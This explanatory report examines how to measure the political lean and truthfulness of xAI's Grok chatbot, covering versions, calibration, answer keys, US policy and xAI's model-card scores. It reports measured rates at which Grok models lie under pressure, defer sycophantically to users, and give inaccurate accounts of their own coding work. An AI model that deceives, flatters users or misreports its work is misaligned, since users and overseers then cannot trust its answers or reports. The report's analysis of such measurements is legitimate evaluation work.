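# Measuring the political lean and factual reliability of Grok

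## Grok, its versions, and what its maker says it is for

Grok is the name of both a chatbot and the series of large language models behind it. A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to write replies to what a user types. Elon Musk's company xAI released the first Grok in November 2023, about a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its main rivals are ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The name is a verb that the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein coined for understanding something deeply.

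Musk and xAI call Grok "maximally truth-seeking" and say it is free of the left-wing bias they see in other chatbots. Anyone can test these claims by asking Grok questions and recording its answers. Academics, journalists and research groups have done so many times, but their results often disagree, partly because they did not all test the same thing. Grok changes every few months, and it behaves differently depending on how people access it.

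The company's name has changed too, though nearly everyone who has studied Grok knows its maker as xAI. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. According to The Standard's *Elon Musk renames SpaceXAI to SpaceX Super Intelligence*, xAI became SpaceXAI in July and SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, in October. Cybernews' *Musk renames SpaceXAI following Trump's “super intelligence” demand* puts the first change in February.

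### How people reach Grok

Most people use Grok through the consumer app, on grok.com or on a phone, where they type a question and get a private answer. Grok also has a public account, @grok, on X (formerly Twitter). Users can tag it under someone else's post, for example to ask whether the post is true, and everyone reading the thread can see Grok's reply. SpaceX now runs X and Grok in the same division, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

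Software developers can use Grok through its API (application programming interface), which lets a program send text to the model and get text back. xAI opened it as a public beta on 4 November 2024, according to the company's log for developers, SpaceXSI's *Release Notes* (2026). Researchers like the API because a short script can send thousands of questions and save every answer.

Grok also writes most of Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Musk launched in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, though some of its articles are copied or adapted from Wikipedia. Readers see existing articles rather than answers to their own questions. They can suggest corrections but cannot edit the articles.

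Grok can give different answers in the app and through the API, even when both use the same model. The main cause is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that the user normally never sees. xAI writes the system prompt for the app, while developers using the API can write their own or leave it out. Kröger and Barkett (2025) point out in *Don't Change My View* that even small edits to a system prompt can change both the tone and the substance of what a model writes. They studied such changes with pairs of prompts. In one pair, the neutral prompt was a single sentence calling the model a helpful assistant, and the other added that the model was a Christian who believes the Bible is true. A sentence added to the system prompt applies to every conversation that uses it. A researcher who tests the API without xAI's system prompt may therefore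 learn more about the model than about the Grok people use in the app.

Web search is another difference. A model can answer from what it learned in training or from web pages and X posts that it looks up first. With search on, the answer depends partly on what the search finds that day. Grok gained web search for ordinary users in November 2024, but SpaceXSI's log shows that xAI added live search to the API only on 20 May 2025 and made web search and X search generally available as separate tools that October. Anyone who sent questions to Grok 2 or an early Grok 3 over the API, without building their own search system, was therefore testing what the model had learned in training. Grok might have done better or worse with search, depending on whether it found a good newspaper or a false post.

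Researchers can't easily read ten thousand free-text answers, so many use an LLM judge, a second language model that scores each answer according to instructions such as "rate how far this favours one party". This is cheap and fast. But the judge has its own biases, possibly political ones, so its scores can be trusted only as far as someone has checked them against human readers' judgments.

### The versions

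The table shows when each version became available to the public and when, according to the company's log, it became available on the API.

| Version | Public release | On the API |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | August 2024 | 14 December 2024 |
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 3 April 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 9 July 2025 |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 19 November 2025, as Grok 4.1 Fast |
| Grok 4.20 | February 2026 (beta) | 10 March 2026 |
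| Grok 4.3 | April 2026 | no entry in the log |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 8 July 2026 (17 July in the EU) |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | 21 September 2026 |

The numbers run as decimals, so Grok 4.20 is older than Grok 4.3.

A version number alone doesn't show which model was tested or how it was run. The only Grok 4.1 variant in the log is Fast, which xAI tuned for calling outside tools, so "Grok 4.1" in an API test may not be the model that app users had. xAI also ran Grok 4.1 quietly on live traffic for two weeks before announcing it, so some people who chatted with Grok in early November 2025 were using a newer model than they knew. Grok 4.5 went to developers first. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) lists two coding products and the developers' console as the places where it launched. Grok 4.7 has a setting with four levels for how much it reasons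 before answering, so two people can test the same version by the same route and still run it differently.

Grok 4.7 is the current version as of early December 2026. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reported that it uses a new base model, the product of the first stage of training, which companies often reuse across releases. Results from earlier versions may therefore not apply to it. Grok 4.8 has not been generally released. Musk said on 10 November that it was still in training and would go first to a limited group (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, 2026). At the end of the month, a consultancy's newsletter, Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026), still listed it as in beta with no release date.

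### What Musk says truth-seeking is for

Musk was talking about "truth-seeking" AI before Grok existed. In April 2023 he told the television host Tucker Carlson that he planned a chatbot called TruthGPT, "a maximum truth-seeking AI", and complained that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be politically correct. When xAI launched that July, he said in a talk that Fortune (2023) covered that the safest AI to build is one that is "maximally curious and truth-seeking". According to a transcript on Readwise, a site for saving reading notes, he explained that people may never fully reach the truth but should aspire to it and "minimize the error between what you think is true and what is actually true".

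Musk's argument is roughly that a curious superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would want to keep humans around. It would value what is interesting, and humanity is more interesting than its absence. Musk's comparison was with the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system. Dezeen, relaying a Reuters report, described relying on an AI's curiosity to make it safe as an alternative to programming it with morality.

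The argument is weak where it moves from "interesting" to "safe". Biologists find mice very interesting and still harm them in experiments. An accurate picture of the world also doesn't determine what a system will do with it. A con artist, for example, needs true beliefs about the victim in order to cheat them.

Musk also has a second argument, which doesn't depend on the AI finding anyone interesting. According to MuskWiki, a fan site that paraphrases a 2024 interview, he holds that nobody should ever train an AI to lie, because a system that learns to accept small lies may reason its way to catastrophic conclusions. This helps explain why he treats political bias in a chatbot as a danger and not just an annoyance. "The danger of training AI to be woke – in other words, lie – is deadly", he once wrote to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. ("Woke" is a word that American conservatives use,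 mostly as an insult, for left-wing attitudes to race, gender and social justice.) Here Musk equates being woke with lying. If one accepts that, removing left-wing answers automatically makes a chatbot more truthful, and no test is needed. Otherwise, somebody has to check which answers are false.

Musk has kept using the slogan "maximally truth-seeking" through several versions of Grok. PolitiQuote's *The goal with XAI is to have a maximally truth seeking AI* transcribes a clip from an event with President Trump and Saudi royalty, in which Musk gave this as the company's goal and said that an AI needs this quality to understand the universe. In July 2026 he used the slogan again when comparing Grok 4.5 with competitors, although Axios noted that xAI was pitching the model mainly as a tool for coding and office work.

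xAI has put the aim into Grok's instructions as well. Many companies keep their system prompts secret. xAI has published a number of Grok's, and among the published instructions is one to take a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" on political questions. An instruction like this is good evidence of what the company wanted at the time it wrote it. It is much weaker evidence of what Grok does, and xAI has rewritten Grok's prompts repeatedly, sometimes within days.

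### Accuracy, neutrality and bluntness

xAI made its boldest version of the claim in March 2026, during the rollout of Grok 4.20. A spokesperson told Fox News that the model was "the only non-woke AI in existence" and gave "unfiltered, evidence-based answers", and that the "woke mind virus" had "lobotomized" every other major model. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20*, the page on which Google offers the model to business customers, doesn't mention politics. It says the model has "extremely low hallucination rates", meaning that it rarely makes things up.

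Grok's maker makes three separate claims about it. The first is accuracy, meaning that what Grok states as fact is true. The second is political neutrality, meaning that Grok has no political lean (no consistent tilt towards the positions of one side of a country's politics) and is even-handed (it gives equally helpful and serious answers to matching requests from opposite sides). The third is bluntness, meaning that Grok gives a yes or a no when a user asks for one, where other chatbots hedge or decline.

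A chatbot can be accurate, neutral or blunt without being the other two. It could get every fact right and still lean politically by mentioning only the facts that suit one party. It could also be neutral but unreliable, if it invented scandals about both parties at the same rate. Bluntness is the easiest of the three to produce, because even random yes-or-no answers are blunt. It can also make an answer less accurate, since a chatbot that says "yes" when the evidence is mixed is overclaiming and should have hedged.

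The campaign for Grok 4.20 relied heavily on the third claim. Musk and other users of X posted screenshots in which four chatbots answered the same questions about politics, two of them with an explicit demand for a yes or a no. Fox News described three of these comparisons:

| Question | Grok | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is America on stolen land? | No | Yes, as the "short answer" | Yes, in the end | "Complex" |
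| Is President Trump racist? | No | Declined to choose | Declined to choose | Declined to choose |
| Was Trump right to authorize the strike on Iran? | Yes | No | Declined to choose | Declined to choose |

Musk wrote above the first comparison that Grok was "the only AI that doesn't equivocate". His own screenshots count against this, because ChatGPT and Claude also took a side in them. Three of the four chatbots committed to an answer, with varying amounts of preamble, and Grok differed from the other two in taking the opposite side.

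The United States acquired its land through purchases, treaties, broken treaties, wars and forced removals, and little of that history is disputed. Whether "stolen" is the right word for all of it is a legal and moral judgement, and a one-word reply doesn't show which part of the question the chatbot has answered. On the Iran question, Grok said yes and ChatGPT said no. The answers were equally blunt, so bluntness doesn't make an answer true. That question also has no agreed correct answer unless somebody first decides what would make a military strike right. Katie Miller, a podcast host and former adviser to Musk's government cost-cutting project, nevertheless wrote on X, "Truth-seeking is @grok's best feature."

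If the screenshots show anything about neutrality, they look worse for xAI than for its rivals. All three of Grok's answers are probably the ones a Trump supporter would have wanted, and a flat yes on whether the president was right to bomb another country is partisan in the ordinary sense of the word. But there are only three questions, and the people who posted the screenshots were promoting the product and could choose which ones to post. A model may also answer differently when asked again, and a screenshot of one reply doesn't show the system prompt or what the user typed earlier. A fairer test would at least also ask, in the same words, whether a Democratic president is racist or was right to order a strike. It would repeat each question many times and compare how often each chatbot says yes, says no or declines.

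## What "maximally truth-seeking" could mean as something measured

A test can only score a chatbot's answers, not its aims, so measuring truth-seeking requires choosing properties that a truth-seeking chatbot should have and finding a numerical measure for each. The table lists six such properties.

| Property | What the tester does | What the tester reports |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Asks questions that have known answers | Share of answers that are correct |
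| Calibration | Also asks how sure the model is | Brier score or calibration error |
| Abstaining when ignorant | Asks hard questions and accepts "I don't know" | Wrong answers and non-answers, counted separately |
| Honesty | Asks about the same fact with and without pressure to lie | Share of answers that contradict what the model says without pressure |
| Changing with the evidence | Adds good evidence, or only an insistent user | How far the answer moves in each case |
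| Independence from user and owner | Varies the user's stated opinion, and checks answers against the owner's public views | Share of answers that follow the user or the owner |

Accuracy is the most familiar of these. Measuring it requires an answer key, the set of answers that a test counts as correct. A separate discussion below covers the problems with answer keys.

Calibration is the match between how confident a chatbot is and how often it is right. If a chatbot is well calibrated, about 80% of the claims it calls 80% likely turn out to be true. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, rewards both calibration and knowledge. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all the claims, where *p* is the probability the chatbot gave a claim and *o* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1.

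Suppose four chatbots judge the same four claims, three of them true and one false, and each chatbot gives every claim the same probability.

| Probability given to every claim | Penalty on each true claim | Penalty on the false claim | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.245 |

The chatbots at 75%, 90% and 99% tie on accuracy because they all get the same three claims right. The one at 75% has the best Brier score because its confidence matches how often it is right. More generally, if a share *q* of the claims is true and a chatbot gives every claim probability *p*, its expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². This is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*, so overstating or understating confidence makes the expected score worse. But the chatbot at 75% still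 gives the false claim the same probability as the true ones. A chatbot that gave the true claims 95% and the false one 10% would score about 0.004.

Honesty is different from accuracy. A chatbot that repeats a wrong date it learned in training is mistaken, but it isn't lying. The usual test of honesty is MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that Richard Ren and colleagues published in 2025. xAI uses it too, and its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), a document about the model's tests and limits, explains the procedure. The tester first puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, such as playing the press officer of a company with something to hide. The tester then asks about the same fact in a neutral setting. The model has lied if its neutral answers are consistent and its answer under pressure contradicts them.

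A model can therefore get a perfect honesty score while being wrong about nearly everything, as long as it is wrong in the same way each time. It can also avoid being counted as dishonest if its neutral answers vary, because it then has no settled belief to contradict.

A truth-seeker should also change an answer by about the right amount when the evidence changes. Suppose a chatbot gives a rumour a 20% chance of being true, then reads a document that is four times as likely to exist if the rumour is true as if it is false. The odds go from 1:4 to 4:4, so the chatbot should now say 50%. If a user merely repeats "I'm sure it's true", that adds very little evidence, and the answer should barely change. Testers need to try both new evidence and mere insistence, because a model that never changed any answer would get a perfect score for resisting pressure.

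Sycophancy, or giving in to the user, is fairly easy to test by asking the same question with and without the user's opinion attached. Independence from the owner is harder to test, because nobody outside xAI can see how Grok would answer if someone else owned it. A tester can check whether Grok is closer to Musk than other companies' models are on topics where he has taken a public position, but Grok might agree with him because he is right.

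### Why "maximally" has no single score

A chatbot can improve on one of these properties and get worse on another, so "maximally" needs a rule for weighing them against each other. This is true even if one counts only right answers, wrong answers and non-answers.

A hypothetical model faces 100 questions. Its confidence is fairly high on 60 of them, and it would get 55 of those right and 5 wrong. On the other 40 it would be guessing, and would get 15 right and 25 wrong. The company could release this model in two forms. An Answerer replies to everything and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. An Abstainer says "I don't know" to the 40 hard questions and gets 55 right and 5 wrong. A scoring rule could give one point for a right answer and nothing for a non-answer, and subtract a penalty for each wrong answer.

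| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answerer | Abstainer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 55 |
| 0.25 | 62.5 | 53.75 |
| 0.6 | 52 | 52 |
| 1 | 40 | 50 |
| 3 | −20 | 40 |

The Answerer wins if the penalty for a wrong answer is below 0.6, ties at 0.6, and loses above it. With a penalty *k*, a guess that has probability *p* of being right scores *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, so guessing raises the expected score only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). At *k* = 0.6 this threshold is 37.5%, which is the share of the hard questions the model got right (15 out of 40).

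Both forms contain the same knowledge, and no fact about the world determines what *k* should be. In a pub quiz it is 0. If a user asks whether a named politician took a bribe, 3 may be far too low. xAI's praise for a chatbot that gives a straight answer amounts to choosing a low *k*, at least for the questions in its advertising. That preference is defensible, but preferring the Abstainer doesn't mean caring less about the truth.

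Testers can avoid choosing by publishing all three counts. *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success* (Cross, 2026) reports results from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gave the model 47% for accuracy and a 29% "hallucination rate" on a test of factual knowledge. The hallucination rate is the percentage of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to get right, where it could have declined to answer. Out of every 100 questions, Grok 4.7 therefore got 47 right and about 15 wrong, and gave no full answer to the other 38 or so. A rival that answered all 100 and got 60 right would score higher if wrong answers carried no penalty. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the rival would score 20 points and Grok 4.7 about 32.

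### Who writes the answer key

An accuracy score can't be more reliable than the answer key behind it. This matters a great deal when scoring answers about politicians' claims, though hardly at all for the date of an election. A study of fact-checking by chatbots illustrates this, although it didn't test Grok.

Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes how Matthew DeVerna and three colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated the claims across 18 years. The models had to predict which of six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", PolitiFact had given each claim.

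The models did badly when answering from memory, with macro F1 scores from about 0.1 to 0.3. The F1 score for a label combines how often a model is right when it uses that label with how many of the claims that carry the label it finds, and macro F1 is the unweighted average over all six labels. Random guessing among six equally common labels would score about 0.17, so the weakest models did roughly as well as chance. Letting models reason at length before answering raised scores by only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's models rarely found anything relevant.

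Part of this failure comes from the answer key. A model that labels a claim "False" when PolitiFact rated it "Pants on Fire" gets no more credit than one that labels it "True", though the first correctly identified the claim as false. PolitiFact reserves "Pants on Fire" for claims that are both inaccurate and ridiculous, and ridiculousness is partly a matter of judgment. Collapsing the six labels into two would make the test more forgiving and probably more useful, but someone would have to decide what to do with "Half True".

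DeVerna and colleagues then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, choosing the most relevant ones for each claim. Scores rose by 233% on average, and the best set-up went from 0.27 to 0.90. They conclude that models lack the right information more than the ability to reason about it. This seems right, but PolitiFact also wrote the answer key, so the experiment partly measures how well a model can agree with PolitiFact after reading its work. If PolitiFact got a claim wrong, a model had to repeat the mistake to be marked correct.

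Professional fact-checkers don't always agree with each other. In a 2018 paper, the political scientist Chloe Lim compared PolitiFact's ratings with those of The Washington Post's Fact Checker. The two agreed fairly well on plain truths and plain falsehoods, but much less on claims that are partly true or leave something out, which politicians often make. When two competent teams rate a claim differently, no model can match both, so a difference of a few points between two chatbots on such claims may not show which is more accurate.

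The choice of questions also shapes the result, even if every answer in the key is right. Fact-checkers pick claims that are prominent and doubtful, so their archives aren't a fair sample of what politicians say. People have made similar arguments about the claims that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, chooses for its chatbot tests. DeVerna and colleagues used NewsGuard's ratings to assess the sources that search-enabled models cited. Nearly 99% of the sources counted as "Generally Credible", but the mix leaned left, even after the researchers took PolitiFact out. They leave open whether the lean comes from the models, the search systems or what is available online.

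Questions of value have no answer key. Police records, if they are decent, can settle whether crime rose in a city after 2020, but facts alone can't settle whether the country should admit fewer immigrants, even though they bear on it. Many political questions, such as "Is America on stolen land?", mix fact and value. When Musk called other chatbots' replies to that question "weak sauce", as the games site Attack of the Fanboy reported, he was judging them against his own opinion. A tester can still measure even-handedness on such questions, but shouldn't add that score to an accuracy score, because the two measure different things.

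### When accuracy and equal treatment conflict

Suppose 30 of 100 posts from one party's politicians are false, and 15 of 100 from the other party's. A perfect fact-checker would flag the first party twice as often as the second, and people who see only the totals would probably call it biased.

The company behind it could stop the complaints by making it flag both parties' posts at the average rate, 22.5 per 100. For every 100 posts from each party, it would then miss at least 7.5 of the first party's false posts and wrongly flag at least 7.5 of the second party's true ones. That makes at least 15 errors in 200 posts, so its accuracy could be at most 92.5%.

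Choosing a different common rate doesn't help. If the checker flags 15 posts from each party, it misses 15 of the first party's false posts. If it flags 30 from each, it wrongly flags 15 of the second party's posts. Every common rate between 15 and 30 produces at least 15 errors, and any rate outside that range produces more. The minimum number of errors when flagging both parties equally is the difference between their actual numbers of false posts.

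Equal treatment could instead mean equal error rates, so that a true post is as likely to be wrongly flagged, and a false one as likely to be missed, whichever party it comes from. A checker that makes no errors meets this standard, so this kind of fairness doesn't conflict with accuracy. It is probably what most people would want from a fact-checker if they thought about it, though it is much harder for outsiders to measure than a count of flags.

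Less accurate checkers also look more balanced. A checker that misjudges one post in ten, whichever party wrote it, flags 27 of the first party's 30 false posts and 7 of its 70 true ones, for a total of 34. It flags 13.5 of the second party's false posts and 8.5 of its true ones, for a total of 22. The ratio falls from 2 to about 1.5 only because of the checker's errors. A checker that flipped a coin would, on average, flag both parties equally.

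A count of verdicts by party, such as researchers have made for Grok's replies on X, therefore can't show on its own whether a chatbot is biased. Someone also has to check the posts against an answer key, and if the people who wrote the key favour one party, the figures of 30 and 15 may be wrong. The sample could mislead too, if users mostly ask for checks on the first party's wildest posts and the second party's ordinary ones.

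### The US government's definition

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), the order tells agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It is meant to keep out models with "ideological biases or social agendas", and it gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example.

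The White House Office of Management and Budget defined both principles in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, guidance issued on 11 December 2025. In the guidance, truth-seeking means that a model answers truthfully when users ask for facts or analysis. The model must put "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means that the model is a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

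The definition of truth-seeking covers accuracy and at least part of calibration. It tends to favor the Abstainer because it requires expressing doubt where the evidence is poor, so a flat yes or no to a contested question would often fall short. But the definition doesn't specify a test, an answer key or a pass mark, so two officials could reach opposite verdicts on the same answers.

The neutrality principle is even harder to apply. It forbids developers from intentionally adding partisan judgments, but testing a model's answers can't reveal intentions. A model might lean left because of what people write on the internet, without anyone at the company wanting it to. That wouldn't violate the ban on intentional partisan judgments, though it might violate the general demand for neutrality. The exception for judgments that the user can see is broad, since a company that published a slanted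 system prompt could argue that users had access to the slant. The order also gives diversity policies as its example of an ideological agenda, which is itself a position on a subject that divides the two American parties.

The guidance rightly doesn't require equal results. A perfect checker would satisfy both principles even if it flagged one party twice as often as the other, because it wouldn't be manipulating anything.

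*OMB Releases Guidance on Trump’s ‘Woke AI’ Executive Order* (Kraus, 2025) describes the seven-page memo as a set of transparency requirements for the models that agencies buy. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that companies seeking contracts must measure political bias in their models and disclose it. Without a common method, each company can presumably pick its own. But Crowell & Moring warned clients that they could lose a contract if they break its new clauses.

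The memo took effect on 11 March 2026. It lapses on 11 December 2027 unless the budget director acts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*. Agencies have begun to pass on its requirements. In a procurement letter, the Department of Energy (2026) wrote that agencies must enforce the two principles when they buy language models.

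### What xAI publishes about Grok

xAI's own documents come closest to a definition in the card for Grok 4.6. There, in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the company ties its mission of truth-seeking to "factual correctness, informational recency, and verifiability". Political neutrality isn't on that list, and neither is calibration.

xAI has nevertheless published scores for most of the six properties, though never for all of them at once, mainly for safety reasons. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) treats deception and sycophancy as tendencies that might make it harder for people to keep control of an AI system. In the table, lower scores are better, and a dash means the company gave no score.

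| Version | Dishonesty | Sycophancy on factual questions | Sycophancy in open conversation | Calibration error | Political bias | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | 7% | 36% | 0.58 | 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1 | – |
| Grok 4.20 (single agent) | 27% | 4% | 35% | 0.19 | – | – |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.67%, new grading | 0.01% | – | – | 20.4%, new definition | 0.98% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.90%, new grading | 0.04% | – | – | – | 1.7% |

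The measured dishonesty rate fell from 27% to under 1%, but the company changed the grading in between. For Grok 4.5 it switched to "MASK-Rectified", which no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. There is a good case for this change, since an actor who says "I am the Prince of Denmark" isn't lying, and the original test relies heavily on assigned roles. But the company hasn't published a score for one model under both gradings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall comes from a more honest model and how much from more lenient grading.

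The drop from 43% to 27% is easier to trust because xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) compares the two models directly on a modified version of MASK. xAI thinks the improvement may come from Grok 4.20 following instructions better. Grok 4's honesty also depended partly on instructions, since xAI lowered its lying rate by telling it in the system prompt to be honest. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the company had moved to training for honesty. This should make the honesty more robust, because developers can rewrite a system prompt but can't easily undo training.

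Even 43% met xAI's own standard at the time, which was a limit of 50%. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticised xAI for setting the limit there and pointed out that Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers that xAI released a week after publishing the limit, scored 71.9%. xAI explained that few people would use that model as a general assistant. This may well be true, but xAI waived the limit so soon that it was hardly a constraint.

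MASK tests what a model says under pressure, so it can miss other kinds of dishonesty. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) describes a second test, which compares the model's account of its own programming work with the files it left behind. Grok 4.5's reports were fully true 84% of the time, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 38% for GLM 5.2, the two rivals tested. Grok 4.5's 84% is still well below the 99% that its MASK-Rectified score suggests.

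The sycophancy results depend even more clearly on the choice of test. In the factual version, which Anthropic designed, the user asks a question with one right answer and suggests a wrong one. In the cards' example, the user thinks, but isn't sure, that baking soda contains nitrogen. Grok 4.20 changed its answer in only 4% of cases. For the open version, xAI took real conversations with Grok and made two copies of each, changing what the user believes. In a conversation about UFO sightings, for example, the user believes in aliens in one copy but not in the other. Grok 4.20's replies differed substantially in 35% of the pairs, hardly better than Grok 4's 36%. The version of Grok 4.20 that runs several agents at once did slightly worse, at 38%.

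Political conversations are much more like the UFO example than the baking soda one. A person who asks Grok about immigration usually reveals an opinion, and the reply can lean towards it without stating anything false. That makes the 35% the more worrying figure for Grok's politics, but the cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 omit that test and report only the factual version, with scores of 0.01% and 0.04%. For Grok 4.5, the company defines this score as the average drop in accuracy when the user adds something misleading. A drop of 0.01% is a net loss of one answer in 10,000, so either the company used a very large set of questions or somebody wrote a percent sign after a fraction, in which case the real figures would be 1% and 4%.

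Sycophancy scores rose between Grok 4 and Grok 4.1. Grok 4 had scored 0.07, while Grok 4.1 scored 0.19 with reasoning and 0.23 without, according to figures Gizmodo took from the Grok 4.1 model card. None of the scores in these cards measures the other half of the property, which is whether Grok changes its answer when a user brings good evidence.

xAI measured calibration on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions so hard that models got most of them wrong at the time. The model gives an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. xAI sorts the answers into ten bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band, squares the gaps, averages them with more weight for fuller bands, and takes the square root. A model that was 80% sure of every answer and right 22% of the time would score 0.58, as Grok 4 did. Grok 4.20's 0.19 is a large improvement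 (0.26 with several agents), and it is probably the best evidence in any of the cards that Grok got better at something close to truth-seeking. It concerns expert academic questions, though. A model may know how shaky its chemistry is and still be overconfident about politics.

Political bias has the least stable measure. For Grok 4, xAI wrote pairs of questions with the two sides swapped, such as "Are conservatives more violent than liberals" and the reverse. An LLM judge compared the tone of the two replies and gave 0 for no bias, 0.5 for some and 1 for significant bias. The average of 0.36 could mean some bias in 72 pairs out of 100, or significant bias in 36 and none in the rest. A model that always favours liberals also gets the same score as one that always favours conservatives, or one that tends to agree with whatever the question suggests. xAI says its system prompt "sharply" reduced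 bias, but published only the score with the prompt in place. It also reported no check of the judge against human readers.

For Grok 4.5 the company called the measure "Epistemic Bias" and widened it. A reply now counts as biased if it frames facts more favourably to one side, or if it gives an opinion where the model should stay neutral. The result was 20.4%, which SpaceXAI described as "contained". The difference between this and 36% doesn't measure progress, because the 36% is an average of grades and the 20.4% is a rate under a broader definition. The new definition also seems to conflict with the campaign for Grok 4.20, because Grok's unqualified yes on the Iran strike looks like a fault under it.

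The card for Grok 4.6 has no political bias score. The introduction to its behaviour chapter still mentions neutrality, but the chapter reports only on honesty and sycophancy. xAI may give bias figures privately to agencies that want to buy Grok.

Other companies' figures are no easier to compare. OpenAI told Miller, a Fox News reporter, that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show detectable political bias. Grok's 20.4% is about two thousand times as high, but xAI asked only about contentious issues, whereas OpenAI's statement covers real traffic as well as test questions. Most people who use ChatGPT are asking about things like recipes or spreadsheets. If one conversation in a thousand were political and 5% of those came out biased, the overall rate would be 0.005%.

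"Hallucination rate" is just as ambiguous. On xAI's internal test, Grok 4.6 made unsupported claims 1.7% of the time, compared with 1.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 3.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis gave Grok 4.7 a hallucination rate of 29%. xAI looks for unsupported claims in replies to people seeking information, while Artificial Analysis calculates its rate only over the questions that a model failed to get right, so the gap is not evidence that Grok got seventeen times worse in six weeks.

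Scores for dishonesty, sycophancy and unsupported claims all got worse between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. The changes are small in absolute terms, and the company gives no margins of error. The dishonesty rates, for example, work out to about 7 lies per 1,000 questions for Grok 4.5 and 19 for Grok 4.6. Still, even by the company's own measures, a newer version evidently isn't always more truthful.

The cards contain mistakes as well. xAI corrected Grok 4.6's honesty score within five days of the card's date. The Grok 4.5 card lists scores of 38.4% for Grok 4.5 and 40.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 on a web-search question-answering test, and lists the same scores for both models on an unrelated test about databases. A month later, the Grok 4.6 card listed 85.3% for Grok 4.5 and 84.8% for Claude on the search test, so somebody probably pasted the wrong numbers into the earlier card in July.

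The company has also published its results unevenly. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that the model launched without a model card. The card that now exists is dated six weeks after the launch. The company wrote the cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 before either model was in the consumer app or on X, so those scores describe what developers were using. SpaceXAI's launch post, *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), gives results for coding, legal work and medical reasoning, but none for honesty, sycophancy or political bias. The "best-calibrated safeguards to date" it promises refer to how well Grok refuses dangerous requests.

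## Political questionnaires and forced votes

The quickest way for an outsider to measure a chatbot's politics is to give it a forced-choice test. The tester asks it to agree or disagree with a political statement, or to pick a candidate in an election, and doesn't accept a refusal or a balanced answer. The answers are easy to count, and every chatbot can get the same questions. Grok has come out left of centre in some of these tests and far to the right in another.

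### From 62 answers to a position

Many researchers use the Political Compass, a free online quiz. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) describes its 62 propositions, each a single sentence such as "all authority should be questioned". Fourteen are about the economy and 18 about personal values, and the rest cover society, the wider world, religion and sex. Respondents answer each one with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", and there is no neutral option. The website gives every answer a weight and adds the weights up into two coordinates, one from the economic left to the economic right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

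Adding up answers loses information, such as how strong a chatbot's positions are. In a hypothetical quiz with two propositions, one favours free markets and the other favours high taxes on the rich. Agreeing with the first scores +1 and strongly agreeing scores +2, while the same answers to the second score −1 and −2. A chatbot that agrees with both gets a total of 0, and so does one that strongly agrees with both.

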